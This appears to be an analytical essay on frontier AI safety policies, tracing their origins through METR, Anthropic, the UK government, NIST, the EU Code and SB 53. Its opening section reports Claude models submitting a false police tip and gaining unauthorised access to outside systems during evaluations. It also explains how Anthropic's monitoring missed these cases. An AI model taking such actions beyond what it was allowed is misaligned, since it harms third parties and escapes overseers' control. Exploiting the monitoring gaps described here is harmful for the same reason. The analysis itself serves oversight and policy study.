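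The date Anthropic found the tip comes from Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). If that date is right, Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police had not known about the tip until Anthropic told them. It had gone to spam, and nobody had investigated it.

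Most of the delay was therefore a failure of detection, which Anthropic's own accounts of its monitoring help to explain. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's action and alerts a person if the model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. Anthropic had also scanned recent evaluations of unreleased models for escapes and faulty barriers. Both kinds of monitoring could have worked as described and still missed the tip, because Haiku 4.5 was already on sale, its task required internet access, and it had not escaped from anything.

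In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. Staff came across the set in August while gathering files to share with METR for an outside review.

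Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first looked for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged. It reported no further cases of "similar or worse severity". That could be true even if the scan covered the Philadelphia transcript, because Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe than the break-ins. But a reader in September could easily have taken the statement to mean no other real-world incidents remained.

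A single incident can disprove a claim that monitoring catches everything, though Anthropic had not made that claim. It can also expose a particular gap, in this case harmful actions by a model that was allowed to be online. It cannot show how often monitoring fails, because this tip could have been missed by a system that catches 999 out of 1,000 false forms or by one that catches none. Comparing companies by the incidents they disclose would also be unfair, because a company that never searched its logs would have nothing to report.

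The disclosure does not prove that Anthropic is unusually open, because the company may not have had a choice. Stan (2026) noted in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that the White House now requires disclosure. Still, Anthropic published details of its own instructions that outsiders would have struggled to obtain.

The NIST AI RMF would have been a poor test of Anthropic's conduct here. Measure 2.4 covers monitoring systems in production, but this was an internal evaluation. Manage 4.3 covers telling affected communities about incidents, and Anthropic could have claimed to meet it whether it waited nine days or nine months.

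After these cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". It also said it was modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely.

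## Where the developers' safety policies came from

The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI depended on a capability threshold, and the NIST AI RMF has no thresholds of that kind. Such thresholds came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and from Anthropic, which published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023. Governments took up the idea within weeks and pressed other developers to publish their own policies. The NIST framework predates these policies, but there is little evidence that it shaped their rules on severe risks.

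### Four tests of influence

The easiest way to test whether one document drew on another is to check which came first. Anthropic cannot have based its 2023 policy on a law that California passed in 2025. But publication dates are only a rough guide, because authors often see drafts or talk to one another before anything is public.

Explicit credit is usually better evidence, since the people who wrote a policy know what they read. But a company may omit a source, or name one because a regulator expects it, as OpenAI and xAI may have done when they cited standards to comply with SB 53.

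Shared wording or structure can indicate an uncredited source if the match is unusual enough. Two companies that use the same long sentence probably have a common source, but if both write about "residual risk", they may only be using the common vocabulary of risk management.

The hardest thing to establish is what developers would probably have done without a government request. If Larkfield AI, the invented developer, had already set its thresholds when a government asked for them, the request might explain why Larkfield published the thresholds, but not why it had them. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the request, so the best available evidence comes from comparing companies that already had a policy with companies that wrote one afterwards.

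### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | NIST releases version 1.0 of the AI RMF |
| July 2023 | Leading AI companies make voluntary commitments to the White House |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, and METR publishes a general proposal for such policies |
| October 2023 | The UK government publishes a paper on emerging safety processes, and six companies describe their policies at its request |
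| Late 2023 | OpenAI publishes a beta version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments days later |
| March 2025 | METR counts twelve companies with published policies |
| August 2025 | Signatories begin to follow the EU Code of Practice |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| May and June 2026 | OpenAI and xAI issue documents that use the EU Code's terms |

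NIST released its framework about eight months before Anthropic's policy, so the framework could have influenced every policy in the table. The EU Code and SB 53 came too late to inspire the 2023 thresholds, but they could have changed later versions.

Anthropic credits METR with "originating and spearheading" the framework that inspired its approach, although Anthropic published its policy first. METR posted its proposal a week later, on 26 September 2023, with a link to an Anthropic blog post in the first footnote. A reader who had only the dates might wrongly conclude that METR had generalised from Anthropic's example. METR was then called ARC Evals and belonged to the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. It became independent under its present name in December 2023.

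### METR's proposal and Anthropic's first policy

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy in which a developer states how capable a model it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop. METR recommended that such a policy cover five subjects:

- limits, meaning the test results that would show it is unsafe to continue;
- the protections the developer needs to contain catastrophic risks;
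- evaluation procedures that give early warning of dangerous capabilities;
- the response if a model passes the limits before protections improve, including a pause;
- accountability, so that outsiders can check whether the developer keeps its commitments.

One of METR's examples is a model that could guide would-be terrorists through making a biological weapon. The developer would need safeguards that prevent users from getting this help, and security strong enough to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights. It would not deploy the model, even to its own staff, without the safeguards. If its security fell short, it would protect the weights as well as it could and develop no further models with such capabilities until its security improved.

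The developer makes these decisions before it has the model, when it has less to lose by promising to stop. Manage 1.1 of the NIST AI RMF does not require developers to commit in advance.

METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and presented its proposal as a first step that companies could take themselves, not as a substitute for regulation. It hoped that a few developers would adopt policies within months, that outsiders would compare and criticise the policies, and that regulators could later draw on the tested practices and hire the people who had run them. Much of this has since happened, although this does not prove that METR caused it.

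METR also included an exception for a company that believed its competitors were creating unacceptable risks. The company could in some cases continue its work if it had exhausted the alternatives and told its employees, board and government that the work was no longer safe. The provisions on competitors in OpenAI's and Anthropic's current policies address the same problem.

Anthropic also credits a government source. It modelled its AI Safety Levels "loosely" on the US government's biosafety levels, which set stricter rules for laboratories that handle more dangerous biological materials. Anthropic's scheme likewise requires stronger security and safeguards for models with more potential for catastrophe. Anthropic wrote that the measures for level 2, its standard at the time, overlapped significantly with its recent White House commitments. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor METR's proposal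 names NIST.

### The credit that companies give

| Document | Sources it credits for the approach to severe risks | NIST AI RMF |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, announcement of its first policy, September 2023 | METR, US biosafety levels | Not named |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 1.0, May 2024 | UK government paper, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI | Not named |
| Google, annual report, February 2025 | The UK's AI Safety Institute | Named, for Google's wider approach |
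| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | ISO 42001, frontier safety laws, METR, industry practice | Named |
| xAI, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, June 2026 | EU Code, ISO/IEC 42001 | Named |

OpenAI describes its approach as "informed by" the NIST AI RMF and ISO 42001, but says that it "draws on" the proposal for responsible scaling policies "first introduced by METR". The credit to METR is more specific because OpenAI names the idea and its originator, and readers can find that idea in OpenAI's risk tiers. OpenAI does not name any idea that it took from NIST.

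In its 2025 annual report, Google says its general governance reflects key concepts in the NIST AI RMF, but it credits the UK's AI Safety Institute with proposing the approach behind the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on severe risks. Google calls this approach responsible capability scaling. Google had just organised an entire report under NIST's four functions, so it had good reason to credit NIST wherever it could. Its decision to credit the UK institute instead is good evidence that the policy did not originate with NIST.

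### The sources of the UK's approach

Google is slightly inaccurate in crediting the UK AI Safety Institute. It links to *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which the UK Government published on 27 October 2023, days before it launched the institute at its summit on 1 and 2 November. Google may have named the institute because it later took over the subject.

The UK government wrote that it had consolidated "leading thinking" from research institutes, companies and civil society, and that it was not mandating any combination of policies. It thanked the Alignment Research Center, then METR's parent organisation, among other contributors, and shared the document with the companies before publication. The accompanying press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, described responsible capability scaling as "something several are already putting into action".

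METR's footnote also cites a press release by a California state senator and a speech by Michelle Donelan, the UK's technology secretary, that discussed responsible scaling before the paper came out. A nonprofit, a company and at least two politicians were therefore discussing the idea by late September 2023, and it may be impossible to establish who contributed each part.

The UK paper's capability scaling process closely resembles METR's proposal, although it is unclear from the acknowledgement which passages the Alignment Research Center influenced. A developer sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to particular safeguards at each one, and prepares to pause if the safeguards are not ready. The paper's other eight processes cover subjects such as red teaming, security and misuse. Companies had already committed to six of those eight at the White House in July 2023.

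The UK government also added details not in METR's post. It recommended that developers assess the risk remaining after they add safeguards, and suggested criteria for accepting it, such as reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". It also recommended that developers tell the authorities when a model meets a threshold, and again before deploying it. It said thresholds should be testable enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. Few companies have thresholds this testable, judging by SaferAI's scores.

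Google DeepMind named more of its sources than Google's annual report did. It too described its approach as Responsible Capability Scaling when it announced the framework on 17 May 2024. But in a footnote to version 1.0, it cited METR's proposal, Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework alongside the UK paper, and it thanked METR for its expertise. Google DeepMind could therefore have learned of METR's idea from the UK paper, but it had also consulted METR directly.

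Google DeepMind had replaced the UK's term with "Frontier AI Safety Frameworks" by version 2.0, in February 2025, but Google still used the UK's term in its annual report that month. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind still cites the UK paper and METR, and now also cites the page where Anthropic explains how it complies with SB 53.

### The elements METR found in twelve policies

METR studied the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in August 2024 and found nine elements they had in common. It then looked for the same elements in nine newer policies. The table gives METR's counts from December 2025. METR does not compare the elements with the NIST AI RMF, so the matches in the last two columns are approximate.

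| Element | Policies, out of 12 | Nearest NIST item | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Map 1.5, on risk tolerance | None: NIST does not link tolerance to a model's abilities |
| Security of model weights | 11 | Measure 2.7, on security and resilience | Partial: NIST does not mention weights |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | Manage 1.3, on responses to high-priority risks | Close |
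| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Manage 1.1, on whether to proceed | Partial: NIST sets no conditions in advance |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Manage 1.1 | Partial, for the same reason |
| Full elicitation of capabilities | 7 | Measure 2.3, on testing in conditions like those of deployment | None |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Measure 2.6, on regular safety evaluation | Close, though NIST sets no schedule |
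| Accountability | 12 | Govern 2.1 and 2.3, on roles and executives | Close |
| Updates to the policy | 12 | Govern 1.5, on periodic review | Close |

Full elicitation means finding out the most a model can do, for example by giving it extra tools or training it further before a test. Developers need this because a threshold is of little use if the tests underestimate the model. Under Measure 2.3, an organisation tests a system in conditions similar to those it will be used in. This suits a bank's loan software, but it could miss what a model can do for someone who stole its weights, removed its safeguards and added tools that the developer never offered.

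Deployment safeguards, accountability and updates are the only elements that appear in all twelve policies, and all three have close counterparts in the NIST AI RMF. But they are the most ordinary parts of risk management, and a developer could have learned them from NIST, an ISO standard or a bank's risk management practices, so the match is weak evidence that NIST was the source. The policies' more distinctive elements have no counterpart in the framework.

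Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA are the three companies whose frontier safety policies lack capability thresholds, the central idea of METR's proposal. Cohere's policy covers malware, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code, so it is closer to a general risk programme than to METR's proposal.

METR's list favours the oldest policies, because it could not include an element that appeared only in newer ones. METR also had an interest in finding features of its own proposal. But it quotes the relevant passages, so readers can check its counts. Between March and December 2025, the number of policies with deployment safeguards rose from eleven to twelve, and the number with accountability measures from ten to twelve. The number with conditions for halting deployment and the number with conditions for halting development each rose by one. The number with capability thresholds stayed at nine.

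### The EU Code's wording in OpenAI's and xAI's documents

Measure 4.1 of the EU Code, which METR quotes, requires signatories to define risk tiers "in terms of model capabilities". They may add "risk estimates, and/or other suitable metrics". The tiers must be measurable, and each risk must have at least one tier that the model has not reached.

OpenAI's description of its cyber tiers follows this passage closely. The company writes that the tiers quantify "model capabilities", incorporate "risk estimates and other suitable metrics", and are "measurable thresholds". OpenAI also refers to an appendix of the Code when explaining which models count as "similarly safe or safer". These matching details, together with OpenAI's statement that the document is meant to satisfy the Code, leave no real doubt about the source.

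The Code requires the tiers, but OpenAI evidently took their content from thresholds it already had. Its second and third CBRN tiers, including the comparison with the tools available in 2021, are almost word for word the "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical risks in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025.

OpenAI revised the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, while the Code was being drafted, so it could have had early versions in mind. But OpenAI had used graded risk levels since 2023, before that drafting began.

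xAI is more open about its debt to the Code, which it credits in two footnotes. However, these do not account for all the borrowed wording.

| Wording | OpenAI, 2026 | xAI, 2026 | Earlier source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Systemic risk acceptance determination", as a heading | Yes | Yes | Probably the EU Code, which both companies name |
| "Risk estimates" and "other suitable metrics" | Yes | No | EU Code, 2025 |
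| Help for novices compared with the tools of 2021 | Yes | No | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 |
| Models assisting in the "development, preparation, and/or execution" of a threat | No | Yes | Google DeepMind's framework, May 2024 |
| Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, as headings | No | No | NIST AI RMF, January 2023 |

Google DeepMind used the phrase "development, preparation and/or execution" for biological attacks in its first policy, more than a year before the Code took effect. It later extended the phrase to all CBRN threats, and xAI's definition of these risks is almost identical. xAI's definition of harmful manipulation also matches Google DeepMind's nearly word for word, although xAI credits the terminology to the Code in a footnote. xAI's staff quite possibly took the category from the Code and the definition from Google DeepMind.

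OpenAI and xAI both cite the NIST AI RMF in their introductions, then use the Code's terms to describe what they do. Neither refers to a NIST function or subcategory in these passages.

### Companies' influence on NIST and on lawmakers

Companies advised NIST before it drafted the AI Risk Management Framework. In July 2021 the agency published a list of questions about the planned framework, and Google's *Request for Information* (2021) is a ten-page reply. Google called self-regulation and co-regulation the most effective way to deal with a number of AI-related problems, and offered its own AI Principles, toolkits and review process as examples. Several of its requests resemble parts of the framework NIST published in 2023.

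| Google's request | What NIST published | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the framework voluntary | A voluntary framework | NIST had already said it would be voluntary |
| Model it on NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks | Functions divided into categories and subcategories, as in those frameworks | NIST was following its own earlier work |
| Include governance | Govern, one of the four functions | NIST had raised the subject in its questions |
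| Compare AI with the alternatives | Manage 2.1, on considering alternatives that do not use AI | NIST's item is about reducing harm, whereas Google warned against using AI too little |

Google probably did not cause any of these choices alone, and NIST heard from many others. Google's comments matter more for interpreting its later claims. If NIST drew on the existing practice of companies like Google, those companies would find that their practice "reflects key concepts" in what NIST wrote. The resemblance could just as easily be evidence that Google influenced NIST as the reverse.

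METR, the organisation that had proposed responsible scaling policies, also advised NIST in *Comments on NIST's draft document "AI Risk Management Framework: Generative AI Profile"*. However, the profile NIST published contains no capability thresholds.

Lawmakers borrowed more directly from developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, which may include "multiple-tiered thresholds." Nine companies already had capability thresholds in March 2025, six months before Governor Newsom signed the bill, and the legislature called safety frameworks an industry best practice. Anthropic also wrote a proposal for legislators to use, the Frontier Model Transparency Framework. According to CSIS, Anthropic published it around the time of the main debates on the state bills and explicitly intended it to inform them.

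OpenAI's letter *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The enacted law, SB 53, is much narrower on this point. It lets California accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own, but signing the EU Code does not satisfy it.

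The letter also shows which government instruments OpenAI considered a credible substitute for state law. OpenAI named the EU Code and its own testing agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, but did not mention the NIST AI RMF. This was sensible because a testing agreement creates specific obligations and the framework does not. CAISI has since agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, in addition to its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST may well affect frontier models more through this testing than through its framework.

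CSIS describes the relationship between governments and companies as "coevolution". The same few firms commented on most of the proposals, and some of the same experts worked on several. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, supported California's SB 1047 and then chaired a working group for the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair of another group and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. When the same people help write several documents, similar wording may come from their habits rather than from one document influencing another.

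### What would probably have happened otherwise

Governments deserve much of the credit for getting policies published. When sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, only three had detailed policies. Ten months later, twelve companies had them. Two of the new policies, Cohere's and an early draft of xAI's, date from February 2025, when Paris hosted the next international AI summit. Without the Seoul commitments, some of the other nine companies might have kept their rules private or never written any.

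The UK government's request had a similar effect in 2023. In September, Donelan asked companies to outline their policies in nine areas. Six had done so by 27 October, including Amazon and Meta, which did not yet have frontier safety policies. Google DeepMind announced its framework only days before the Seoul summit, so pressure could account for part of the timing. But Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs well before the summit, so the Seoul commitments cannot explain why those policies exist.

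The pressure was also limited, since twenty companies had joined the Seoul commitments by 2025 but METR counted only twelve with policies. METR mentions similar documents from IBM and Samsung but does not include them in its count.

Governments also supplied some common language. Anthropic took the basic design of its safety levels from biosafety rules, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the amount of computation that most state bills still use to define a frontier model. NIST mainly contributed a vocabulary for general AI governance. Google used it for a year, and Microsoft still uses it, although Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard is older than the framework. Without the AI RMF, these companies would have needed different chapter headings, but their thresholds would probably have been the same.

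The case that developers and nonprofits were the source is stronger for the policies' content. METR and Anthropic described capability thresholds linked to safeguards and pauses a month before the UK paper came out, and the UK government said it was reporting on existing practices. OpenAI reused its own thresholds to comply with the EU Code. Bills that would have required much more than companies were already doing mostly failed or lost their strictest provisions. California's legislators, for example, added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Illinois, however, has since approved a bill that keeps such a requirement.

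However, METR and the developers built on earlier work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* explains that developers drew on nuclear energy, finance and national security, and adapted threat modelling from cybersecurity. It also cites official definitions of catastrophe, such as the UK's threshold of more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. As an industry body, the Forum might be expected to emphasise its members' originality, so its account of what they borrowed is fairly credible. The Forum also argues that conventional risk management may be inadequate for some severe risks, which would explain why companies looked beyond general guidance like the NIST AI RMF.

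Binding law has since become the stronger influence on what companies write. OpenAI's coverage of manipulation is the best example. METR's March 2025 study lists persuasion among the risks in the Preparedness Framework. In the next version, released that April, OpenAI dropped persuasion and narrowed its CBRN category to biological and chemical threats. In 2026, OpenAI covered harmful manipulation and all four CBRN threats in its Frontier Governance Framework. The EU Code covers manipulation, but SB 53 does not. OpenAI had dropped the subject from its voluntary policy, so it probably would not have returned to it in this form without the Code.

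Smaller changes at Google DeepMind also suggest the influence of law. In 2024 the company planned to involve outsiders in its process "where appropriate". By 2026 it had changed this to "where required or appropriate" and added a section to its framework on "risk acceptance determination", a phrase OpenAI and xAI also use.

The effect on practice is less clear. OpenAI has set no tiers for manipulation and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It covers nuclear and radiological threats but says it mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical ones. If California and the EU repealed their rules, OpenAI would no longer need the Frontier Governance Framework, but the Preparedness Framework would still contain thresholds for biological, chemical and cyber risks.
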